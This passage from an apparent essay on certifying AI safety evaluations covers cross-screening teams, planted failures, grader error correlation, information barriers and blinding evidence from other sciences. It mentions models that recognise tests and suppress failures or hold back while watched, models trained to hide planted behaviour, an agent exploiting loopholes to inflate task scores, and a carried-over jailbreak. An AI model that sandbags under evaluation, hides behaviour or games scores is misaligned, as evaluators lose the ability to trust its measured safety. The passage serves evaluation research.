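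Two-team cross-screening gives each plan only 2.5%, so it belongs in the second row, or lower if a team proposes several certificates. Even requiring both plans to agree on a claim doesn't let each plan use the full 5% when there are many claims to choose from. One claim might be false in English and another false in Swahili, so there are again two ways to accept a false claim.

Requiring both partitions to pass makes it harder for a good model to succeed. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 74% chance of passing one test of 2,995 cases, but only a 55% chance of passing two. The FDA does not let drug companies loosen the individual tests to compensate, because each test protects against a different important failure. But if the partitions are random halves of one population, they share a single failure rate, so the certifier can pool them and needs 2,995 clean cases in total.

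A certifier who already knows what she wants to certify gains little from having two teams explore for failures. She needs a simple barrier that hides the test cases used for certification from the developer and from whoever writes the test plan. Two teams are more useful when nobody yet knows which failures a certificate should cover.

### Plans too weak to find anything

The reversed null hypothesis ensures enough cases, but not that any of them is hard. A team could choose mild requests, give the model one attempt at each, use a grader that misses subtle harm and get 2,995 clean results. Separating the teams doesn't prevent this, because both could write weak plans, and their agreement might then look like replication. This can happen without dishonesty, since a team that has explored only easy cases may not know what a hard one looks like.

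The certifier can guard against weak plans by setting minimum requirements before either team sees any data. She can start with statistical power, requiring each plan that compares two models to state the smallest difference that matters and the chance that the test will detect it. Kaur calculates that if one model fails 1% of the time and another fails half as often, an evaluator using 520 prompts per model has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance requires about 3,700 prompts per model.

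#### Planting failures

A more direct check is to run the plan on a model known to have the failure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used this check when studying how to reduce misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training. The researchers decided beforehand that they would stop if a published model known to misbehave scored below 15% on their tests, because tests that can't detect misbehaviour can't show that it has been removed. The model passed. The original model, before any such training, gave no misaligned answers, which made it less likely that the grader was labelling acceptable answers as misaligned.

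Both checks are necessary, because a high success rate on planted failures is not enough by itself. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. That attack is nine times as likely to fail against the acceptable model as against the unsafe one. If it instead succeeded against the acceptable model 85% of the time, it would be only one and a half times as likely to fail against that model, and a failed attack would be much weaker evidence that the model is acceptable.

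The certifier also needs a fair number of planted failures. If a plan finds ten out of ten, she can be 95% confident only that it would find at least 74% of failures like them. The plan would have to find 59 out of 59 to raise that 74% to 95%.

Planted failures may also be easier to find than natural ones. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on models trained to hide their planted behaviour, because the behaviour is too easy to find in models that readily disclose it. How researchers build the model also affects how easy the failure is to find. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases planted in medical models. Among the models with a gender bias, an interpretability tool revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of the original model's conversational quality (a correlation of −0.40). A certifier would benefit from using several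 kinds of planted failure, made in different ways. Kaur also notes that a real model may recognise the test and suppress the failure, even if the model with the planted failure did not.

A barrier is useful here because evaluators who know which model contains the plant may search it harder than the model they are supposed to certify. The plants also have to be new each time, since human auditors can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

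Certifiers can check a grader in a similar way, by mixing known harmful answers into the ones it grades. Suppose the grader catches only half of them and misses real failures equally often. Then 2,995 cases with no recorded failure support a limit of 0.2%, twice the intended one. The certifier would need roughly twice as many cases to support the intended limit.

#### Requiring enough effort

The last requirement is a minimum level of elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of how well models could attack simulated computer networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the models. When performance is still rising at the end of a test,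 OpenAI advises evaluators to call the result a lower bound. It treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure.

The certifier can set rules that specify the tools, token budget and hours of expert work each plan must include. She might also require the evaluators to keep raising the budget until the results level off, or to report that the results never did.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

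According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agree that evaluators must specify what they are evaluating for before they develop a test. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook goes further and matches three kinds of claim to the test each needs.

| Claim | Test setup | What to report |
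|---|---|---|
| The system can do tasks of a certain type | The strongest credible tools, prompts and budget that a capable user would have | These choices, the cost, and why they represent such a user |
| One system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with shared or preset software around the models | The shared setup and its known limitations |
| The safeguards can withstand a certain kind of attack | The strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker | The safeguards tested, the attack method and the effort allowed |

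One reproducible success can establish the first claim, at least for the task tested. The second claim compares rates, so it needs a defined set of tasks. The third is about the absence of failures and is the closest to what a certifier says.

For that third claim, OpenAI asks evaluators to match the attacker's capabilities. The UK institute's experts used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to build software that carried a successful jailbreak of GPT-5.5 from one request to the next. A test with simple prompts would have missed how well this worked. But the playbook doesn't specify a maximum failure rate, a number of cases or an error rate, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still declare the safeguards sufficient after three failed attacks.

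Kaur's reporting template includes the number of independent trials, the number of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, and the detection rate on a model known to have the problem. Developers seldom publish even the first two. In nine public safety documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and cases.

OpenAI also wants evaluators to check for misleading results. METR, an outside evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes in which the model had exploited a loophole. A test plan should specify which successes count before anyone knows how much that choice changes the result.

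The playbook leaves open how to test claims about misalignment, which concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. This is a large gap for a certifier because many of the failures she worries about involve a model's tendencies.

### Rare failures and determined attackers

A sceptic may object that no sample can rule out a failure that is very rare, or one that an attacker causes on purpose. The sceptic is right about rare failures. Testers who find no failures in a sample cannot tell a model that never fails from one that fails slightly less often than the limit. At a rate just under 0.1%, a model that handles a million requests a day would fail nearly 1,000 times a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but it is plainly intolerable if the model is helping with weapons.

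Certifying a lower failure rate requires many more test cases. A rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a failure. For one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of roughly three billion. It also describes a way to reduce this number by proving mathematically that a program is safe on most of its inputs and sampling only the rest. If the proof covers 99% of cases, 30 million samples are enough. For an AI agent, a practical substitute might be to remove the tools it would need for the worst failures. For example, an agent with no access to a bank account cannot empty it, so no sampling is needed to rule out that failure.

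Clean results can be informative, so the objection goes too far if it means that they are worthless. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one half the other. If they are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is substantial evidence for that rate. If they are 0.01% and 0.005%, it is only 1.03 times as likely. Evaluators can work out beforehand which case applies, and look for other kinds of evidence if a clean run would provide so little.

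Attackers pose a different problem because they don't pick their requests at random. A red team may find a reliable jailbreak for a model that was correctly certified to fail on fewer than one in a thousand ordinary requests. The certificate offers no protection against somebody who knows the jailbreak, and an attacker who doesn't know one can keep trying until something works.

To certify that a system resists attackers, a certifier has to count whole attacks. If 59 independent red-team campaigns all fail, the certifier can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such campaigns would succeed. This bound applies only to attackers with similar skills, tools and budgets. It may not hold for next year's attackers, because testers can't randomly sample them in advance.

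*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies a related case, in which an AI agent repeatedly attempts a dangerous task with several stages, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Evaluators often test each stage separately by starting the agent there. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every failure in real use would send the agent back to the beginning, evaluators can claim with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent would keep its progress after a failure, they can make that claim for only 10 attempts.

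Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a stage in real use is never higher than it was in the test, whatever happened earlier. Evaluators cannot check this assumption from the test itself. It could be false if the agent learns from its failed attempts, or if it held back while the evaluators were watching.

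## Leaks and shared errors between separated teams

Two-team cross-screening works only if each team knows nothing about the data its plan will run on. A certifier who hides her test cases from the developer relies on a similar separation. The separation can fail because information leaks, but two teams can also make the same mistake without communicating.

### Isolation and independence of error

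Two teams are isolated if no information about one team's data, results or plans reaches the other. Their errors are independent if a mistake by one team does not make the same mistake by the other more likely. If Team A gets a case wrong with probability p₁ and Team B with probability p₂, independence means both get it wrong with probability p₁p₂.

Isolated teams can have related errors because some cases are harder than others. Suppose two graders who have never met look for harmful answers. Nine in ten harmful answers are obvious, and neither grader ever misses one. The rest are highly technical, and each grader misses a random half of those. Each grader therefore misses 5% of all harmful answers. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same answer 0.25% of the time. But they both miss a quarter of the technical ones, which is 2.5% of all harmful answers, ten times as many.

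Teams can also make independent errors without being isolated from each other. If two teams read each other's notes every day but made only typing errors, an error by one team would not change the chance of an error by the other.

The two-team proof adds the two teams' error rates, so it doesn't require their errors to be independent. It does require the teams to be isolated, so a leak between them can break the limit on false findings. If the teams share an error, such as a fault in a grader they both use, the proof's arithmetic still holds for the recorded scores, but both teams can be wrong about the model.

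### Three ways for information to get through

#### People who talk or change teams

Suppose Team B is exploring partition 2 and notices that a new model makes more false reports. Someone mentions this to a friend on Team A, which has not finished its plan for partition 2. Team A's plan then no longer depends only on partition 1, so the proof fails at the same step as when one team explores both partitions. Moving someone from Team B to Team A causes the same problem, because she remembers what she saw in partition 2.

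Even occasional leaks matter. Take the earlier worst case of 20 outcomes with no real effects, in which a team that knows the best-looking outcome in its test data has about a 40% chance of a false rejection. If such a tip reaches Team A in one study out of ten, its average rate of false rejections is

0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.40 ≈ 0.062,

or about two and a half times the limit.

A plan can leak information too. Team A's plan lists whatever looked promising in partition 1, which is where Team B's plan will run. If Team B reads that list before finishing its own plan, it learns about its test data indirectly. Both teams should therefore submit their plans to a sealed, dated log before anyone opens either.

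Some sharing is harmless. Roy and colleagues let everyone see the women's background characteristics and who had had an unwanted pregnancy in both partitions, because only the outcomes had to stay hidden. Similarly, two AI evaluation teams could both read every prompt and know which model version answered it, as long as neither saw the answers in the other partition.

Access logs can show that somebody opened the wrong file, but they don't record conversations. To detect leaks through conversation, a coordinator could plant a decoy. She could add made-up failures involving an invented product to Team B's copy of partition 2, then delete them before the final test. If Team A's plan includes a test for failures involving that product, something has leaked. The decoy would waste some of Team B's time, and it would miss any leak about something else.

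#### A developer who retrains the model

Suppose Team A finds that a model helps with a cyberattack when the user splits the request into small steps. Team A warns the developer, who trains the model to refuse such requests. If the final tests then send the prompts to the model again, they will run on a different model from the one the teams explored. The researchers can avoid this problem if they recorded all the model's answers before the update.

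Team B's plan runs on partition 1, and the developer may have trained the model on those requests. Such training breaks the proof's assumption that each test is valid in the partition where it runs. The model may fail much less often on requests it has trained on than on similar ones, so the test could produce a false certificate. Team A's plan runs on partition 2, where the model's answers now depend on partition 1 through the training, so the partitions are no longer independent. A rejection there may still be correct about the updated model, but it does not confirm what Team A saw in the old one.

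An evaluator can detect an update by comparing fingerprints of the model's weights. A secure enclave can produce these fingerprints without revealing the weights. If she has only API access, she can send the same reference prompts at intervals and look for changes in the answers. She can also write new requests of the kind Team A reported. If the model refuses the reported requests but answers the new ones, the developer has probably trained it on the reported ones.

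If a dangerous failure needs fixing at once, the developer can repair the public model and keep a frozen copy of the old one for the tests.

#### Shared tools, logs and AI assistants

Both teams may use the same AI assistant to read transcripts and write code. If the assistant stores notes between sessions, its suggestions to Team A may draw on Team B's data without anyone on Team A knowing. Once again, Team A's plan would depend on partition 2. A shared dashboard or a shared library of successful attacks could have the same effect.

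A shared grader is easier to overlook. If Team B reads the answers in partition 2 and rewrites the grader's instructions to suit them, Team A's plan will use a grader that Team B tuned on Team A's test data.

Separate assistant accounts with no common memory would prevent most of this leakage. To detect what remains, the evaluators can hide a random string of characters in each partition and search the other team's files and assistant transcripts for it. This search would miss a summary of the data, which would not contain the string, so the evaluators also need a record of every document the assistant retrieved.

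### How well walls have worked in banks

Banks have used information barriers, also called Chinese walls or ethical walls, for decades. A bank's lenders and advisers often hear about a merger or a bad quarter before the public does, and its traders could profit from the news. European law forbids this but lets the bank trade a borrower's shares if a wall keeps the traders from learning what the lenders know. For American securities firms, Hilder Law's *Requirements Under the Insider Trading & Securities Fraud Enforcement Act of 1988* lists controls such as physical separation, need-to-know access, and written records of investigations into trades.

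Nejat Seyhun, a finance professor, concluded in a 2008 article on securities firms that these walls are "porous and ineffective". Avci, Schipani and Seyhun (2018), in *Eliminating Conflicts of Interests in Banks*, repeat that judgment and add evidence from American banks and other advisers. Advising a company can make a firm a temporary insider, which must report its trades in the company's shares. These firms earned over 25% more than the market on such trades, and over 40% more after 2002. The returns suggest that the firms used what they had learned as advisers, but skill or luck could also explain them, and Avci and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are hard to disprove.

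*Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber 2023, revised July 2026) tested the innocent explanations directly. It combined two confidential German data sets for 2012 to 2017, one of every trade by every bank with a German licence and one of large loans. The combined data covered about 168 million trades around 39,994 events at listed companies, such as profit warnings and mergers. A bank counted as having a lending relationship with a company if it was the company's largest lender or provided at least a quarter of its loans.

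Banks with a lending relationship bought more of the borrower's shares before good news and sold more before bad news. The pattern was stronger for unscheduled news, which should be harder to predict. A bank trading at random would choose the right direction both before and after an event 25% of the time, and the banks as a whole did so 25.7% of the time. For unscheduled news that moved the share price by more than 2%, a lending relationship raised the chance of choosing correctly both times by 6.2 percentage points. Each relationship brought in roughly €400,000 of extra trading profit per quarter.

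The main rival explanation is that banks may have more expertise in the companies they lend to. But that expertise should exist before the first loan and remain after the last one, and Haselmann and colleagues found no significant advantage in either period. They also looked at events that involved a borrower and an unrelated company, such as a joint venture. The borrower's bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the unrelated company's shares in the right direction around these events, but had no such advantage around that company's other news. This is strong evidence that the information came from the borrower.

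An earlier study by Griffin and colleagues found little sign of such trading when investment banks advised on takeovers. However, it examined trades by the banks' clients and market-making desks, so both results may be right.

How the information crossed the wall is less certain. Some of it may have gone through risk managers, who can see both sides because regulators want them to consider a bank's lending and trading together. If they hear that a borrower is in trouble and cut the trading desk's limit for that borrower's shares, the traders may guess why. Banks were more likely to close positions that the coming news would have hurt, but private conversations could explain that too. Some banks may also have been hiding their trading. They built profitable positions through many small trades, and the pattern disappeared for news that moved prices by more than 10%, which supervisors would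 have been likely to investigate.

An evaluation project can have the same weakness if its manager sees both teams' results. If she asks Team A to reconsider one hypothesis, or gives it more money for one kind of test, she may hint at Team B's results without stating them. The people who approve plans should therefore not have seen either partition's results.

Evaluators have less to gain from a leak than traders do, although both teams may badly want their findings to replicate. The German study also had no comparison group of banks without walls, so it cannot show how many leaks the walls prevented. It does show that a required barrier can leak for years without regulators noticing the pattern. One agency held the trading records and another held the loan records, and nobody had linked them for supervision. Access logs and test plans likewise won't reveal leaks if nobody compares them.

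### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. This works very well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

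Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions by email, to avoid passing on hints in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 tests before being included in the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

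Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when only about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of those cases.

Leaks between students probably do not explain the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed, because those faults all appeared in programs from both universities. Some faults came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was not to blame. They suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or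 that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones.

The experiment involved one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. A certifier therefore has no good reason to multiply two evaluators' small error rates and report the product as the chance that both are wrong.

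Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

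### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Two isolated evaluation teams may both use language models to write prompts or grade answers. If the models have the same blind spot, both teams may miss the same failure.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Models used as graders also overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

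Models' errors can overlap more in specialised subjects. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

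Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied models as judges, which is closer to what evaluators use them for. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Putting this into the formula that Kaur applied to related prompts gives the number of independent judges the panel was worth:

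9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Items that people found hard explained only 7% of this shortfall, so the models probably had blind spots that people did not share. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since human judges also disagreed on many of the items.

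It is unclear whether better models will make this problem worse. Kim and colleagues found more overlap among accurate models, but in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that the stronger of their twelve models failed in more distinctive ways on programming problems. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and today's best models are stronger than the ones in either study. None of these experiments tested models on grading harmful answers or writing safety test plans, so evaluators would have to measure the overlap for their own graders.

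### How much separation can still help

A second opinion can still help when its errors are related to those of the first. Nogueira and colleagues found that a majority vote of three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the gain that independent errors would have brought. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was 24% to 27%. Changing the prompt or the programming language mattered much less than changing the model.

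Voting also helped in the experiment by Ron and colleagues. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million cases, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and the other two programs in a group could always outvote it. Voting did not help where two of the three programs had made the same geometrical mistake. About a third of the groups still failed, on an average of 416 cases. Separate work can therefore be very good at removing mistakes that only one team makes, yet leave shared mistakes in place.

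Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the remaining risk. If two graders miss harmful answers at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both miss the same answer with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In their own experiment, 15 models judged whether claims were true, and the researchers read the judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

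The choice of family matters much less than each grader's accuracy. Suppose that two graders each miss 20% of harmful answers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both miss about 10%. Choosing the second grader from another family, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, reduces this to about 8%, whereas halving each grader's error rate reduces it to about 4%. Adding a second grader from another family is still a large improvement over using one grader, because it cuts the missed answers from 20% to about 8% if the evaluator investigates every answer that either grader flags. Independent graders would miss only 4%, however, and a second grader also means more false alarms to check.

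These figures describe the benefit of using different models, not of isolation. Knight and Leveson had no comparison group of programmers who were free to talk, so their experiment cannot show how many more mistakes the programmers would have shared if they had worked together. Isolation can stop one team's bad assumption from spreading to the other, but it cannot remove one that both teams already hold.

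Evaluators can address some of those assumptions by deliberately giving the teams different methods. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for faults that could affect every copy and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance. At the joint meeting, before anyone sees results, two evaluation teams could agree that one will use a language model to grade false reports and the other will check the reports against logs of what the agent did. If the grading model misread long summaries, only one team's findings would be affected.

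The evaluators can also look for shared errors directly. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the evaluators can detect it without knowing the right answer. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It cannot detect an error when both models consistently accept the same false claim and reject its opposite. To find such errors, the evaluators can give both teams' graders the same answers, already known to be harmful, and count how many both miss.

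## Whether blinding makes results more accurate or more trusted

Even if two teams stay separate and make different mistakes, we still need to know how much their separation improves the findings. Researchers in medicine, biology, psychology and physics have for decades used blinding, which means hiding a fact, such as which patients had the new treatment, from people whose work it might influence. Some have measured the difference this makes, but there seems to be no published measurement for AI safety tests. Most of the evidence is about blinding people who grade or record results, whereas two-team cross-screening restricts what the planners of a test can see.

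### Doctors who know which patients had the treatment

In a clinical trial, someone has to decide whether each patient has recovered. If a wound is almost healed, an assessor who knows that the patient had the new treatment may record it as healed.

The most direct way to measure this bias is to have two assessors examine the same patients, with only one assessor knowing who had which treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 randomised trials that did this and had usable results, covering 4,391 patients. They calculated each treatment's effect twice, once from each assessor's records. The assessments sometimes differed in other ways, such as one assessor examining wounds and the other looking at photographs, but allowing for this did not clearly change the results.

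They measured effects with odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients who fail to recover divided by the number who do. Dividing the odds in the treated group by the odds in the control group gives the odds ratio, and a ratio below 1 favours the treatment. To compare the assessors, Hróbjartsson and colleagues then calculated a ratio of odds ratios:

ROR = OR_unblinded / OR_blinded.

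On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%. Suppose that 50% of untreated patients fail to recover, and a blinded assessor finds that 45% of treated patients fail too. An unblinded assessor with the average bias would report that about 34% of treated patients fail to recover.

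The unblinded assessors were more lenient than the blinded assessors towards both groups, especially the patients who had the new treatment. They recorded 18% fewer failures in the control group and 35% fewer among treated patients.

In the typical trial, reclassifying only 3% of the patients would have removed the bias. The two assessors disagreed about 22% of patients in the typical trial that had data on this, but disagreements distort the comparison only when they favour one group.

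The same could happen when people grade an AI model's answers. Suppose two versions of a model each answer 500 prompts, and each gives 50 harmful answers. A grader who hopes the new version is safer wrongly passes 30 of its harmful answers and makes no other mistakes. She has graded 97% of the 1,000 answers correctly, which would look reassuring in a report. But the harmful-response rate seems to have fallen from 10% to 4%, with a p-value of about 0.0002.

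Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using 36% as a standard correction, because the bias depends on what particular assessors hope or expect. The ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and the unblinded assessor gave the more favourable result in 15 of the 21 trials. In one trial with the opposite result, the new treatment was a pill containing the same drug the control group received intravenously, and the assessors may have expected the pill to do worse.

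### Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones

Hróbjartsson also took part in a larger study, MetaBLIND, which found no such effect. The study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), used 142 meta-analyses, each pooling trials of the same medical question, with 1,153 trials in total. Within each meta-analysis, the researchers compared the trials that used blinding with those that did not, then averaged the differences.

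Moustgaard and colleagues found no clear difference from blinding assessors of subjective outcomes, based on 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses. The average ratio was 1.01, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% chance of containing the true value, under the study's statistical model) of 0.86 to 1.18. Blinding patients or medical staff made no clear difference either. The ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, with wide intervals around both, although one would expect more exaggeration where outcomes depended more on judgement. Moustgaard and colleagues call the overall result surprising and still recommend blinding.

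They offer several ways to reconcile it with the earlier work. One is that blinding matters less on average than most researchers believe, and that trials with two assessors, which are rare, come from unusual settings. Another is that trials with and without blinding differ in other respects. A trial run under everyday conditions, with a wide range of patients and little control over whether they take their medicine, may be less likely to use blinding and may also find a smaller benefit for the same treatment. This would offset the assessors' exaggeration and bring the average ratio close to 1.

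Errors in classifying the trials would also shrink the difference between blinded and unblinded trials. For example, a trial still counts as blinded if an assessor guesses who had the treatment. The selection of trials may matter too. A meta-analysis could contribute only if some of its trials used blinding and others did not, which excluded fields where everyone considers blinding essential.

Chance may also account for part of the gap between the estimates of 36% and zero. Both studies' intervals include ratios between 0.86 and 0.96, so both results are compatible with an average exaggeration of 4% to 14%.

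Moustgaard and colleagues analysed subjective outcomes separately, so the older explanation for weak results, that studies mixed subjective and objective outcomes, does not apply here. Objective outcomes such as death leave little room for judgement, so including them can hide a bias in the subjective ones. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a negligible effect of blinding assessors (a ratio of 1.01) in studies that mixed the two.

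Later reviews mostly support the existence of a bias. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) found a pooled ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) in three studies that compared assessors within the same trials, and 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) in 12 that compared different trials. Comparisons between trials therefore do not always give a ratio near 1, although Pitre and colleagues considered nearly all the studies in their review to be at high or probably high risk of bias. In *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) combined 41 studies and estimated a ratio of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) for subjective outcomes, which they rated as high-certainty evidence. These reviews share some of the same studies, so they do not independently confirm each other.

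The trials with two assessors are stronger evidence on whether knowing the treatment can change someone's judgement, because both assessors judged the same patients. The size of the effect in an ordinary trial is much less certain. None of the assessors chose a hypothesis or a statistical test, so these studies provide little evidence about planners.

### Blind recording in biology

Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, cite a survey of 960 animal behaviour studies, of which only 6.3% used blinding. They looked for pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, one with blind recording and one without, and obtained usable data from 83 pairs. They extracted the results without knowing which experiments were blind. The experiment without blinding had the larger effect in 53 pairs, and on average its effect was about 27% larger.

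This is weaker evidence than the medical trials with two assessors, because the experiments in each pair used different animals and different researchers. The blind experiments also tended to be bigger, with an average sample of 66 compared with 39 in the non-blind ones. Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so if journals prefer significant results, small published studies will report larger effects even when their observers are impartial.

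Holman and colleagues also used software to search thousands of papers across the life sciences. Among 12,710 papers, those without blinding had a higher proportion of significant results. Among 7,644 papers that gave exact p-values, they found no clear difference. *Reporting animal research*, a set of guidelines for animal experiments, cites reviews in which effects were up to 30–45% larger without precautions such as randomisation and blinding, but these figures do not separate the effect of blinding from that of the other precautions.

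Expectations can also influence an experiment before anyone records a result. In an early experiment that Holman and colleagues describe, students timed ordinary rats in a maze. Those who believed their rats were bred for maze-solving recorded better performances than those who believed the opposite. The students may have misjudged what they saw or handled the "clever" rats differently. A red-teamer who chats with a model could similarly press harder on the version she expects to fail. Hiding the version from the grader afterwards would not undo this.

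### Physicists who hide the answer from themselves

In particle physics, instruments record the data, so there is less room for generous grading. But physicists still decide which events to count, which corrections to make and when to stop looking for mistakes, and these choices resemble a test planner's.

In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman describe why some physicists came to distrust choices made by people who could already see the result. The classic example is a group of four measurements of the speed of light, made between 1930 and 1940, that were collectively about 17 kilometres per second too low. One proposed explanation is that an investigator with an odd result searches for errors until the result comes close to the accepted value and then stops, which leaves errors that push the result towards that value uncorrected.

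Klein and Roodman looked for the same pattern in about 80 later measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. They compared each measurement with the average physicists had published before it and with the modern value. For each comparison, they divided the differences by the measurements' stated errors, squared the results and added them up. This sum, called chi-squared, should be about 83 if the measurements scatter around the right value as their stated errors imply. It was 250 for the modern values and 131 for the earlier averages, so the measurements were closer to what physicists believed at the time than to what they believe now.

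This evidence is circumstantial. Klein and Roodman chose the four quantities and acknowledge that this makes the sample biased. They also note that physicists who used the same techniques may have shared errors that nobody had yet discovered. The history of these values suggests that unblinded analysis can go wrong, but it does not measure how much blinding improves accuracy.

Klein and Roodman use an example to show how small biases in choosing selection rules can add up. Suppose that 2,500 background events fall in the region where a new particle might appear, and that ten selection rules each keep 90% of them. About 872 should survive. If the physicist sets each rule while watching the result, and each keeps 1% more events than it should, about 963 survive. The excess of 91 is roughly three standard deviations, and chance alone would produce an excess that large about once in 740 experiments.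 Klein and Roodman add that finding ten rules with this much bias would take some effort, or bad luck.

Physicists have several ways of hiding the answer from themselves. For a 1932 measurement of the electron, Frank Dunnington asked his machinist to build part of the apparatus at an angle close to 340 degrees. He could not calculate his result without the exact angle, and he learned it only at the end. In the KTeV experiment, which measured a slight difference between matter and antimatter, software added a secret random number to the result. The physicists could then refine their corrections without knowing whether the answer was approaching the value they expected. They removed the number a week before announcing the result.

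The hidden signal box is the method closest to using a planner who cannot see the certifying data. Around 1990, physicists on the E791 experiment were searching for a very rare particle decay. They hid the part of the data where the decay would appear, called the box, and used the surrounding data to set all their selection rules. Then they opened the box and found it empty. As in cross-screening, they set the rules using one part of the data and applied them to another.

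Physicists have also divided an analysis between two groups. To determine the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, one group measured a frequency of the particle's motion and the other measured the magnetic field. Each added its own secret number to its result. Neither could calculate the final answer alone, and they combined their work only after both had finished. Unlike the teams in Wisconsin, they did not write plans for each other's data.

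Hiding data can make physicists miss something obvious. One recalled that his group, searching for a rare decay, concentrated so hard on reducing the background that it overlooked a signal it "could have" seen on the first day. Klein and Roodman suggest that fully exploring a sample of the data would have prevented this. Each team also does this in two-team cross-screening.

### An experiment on analysts

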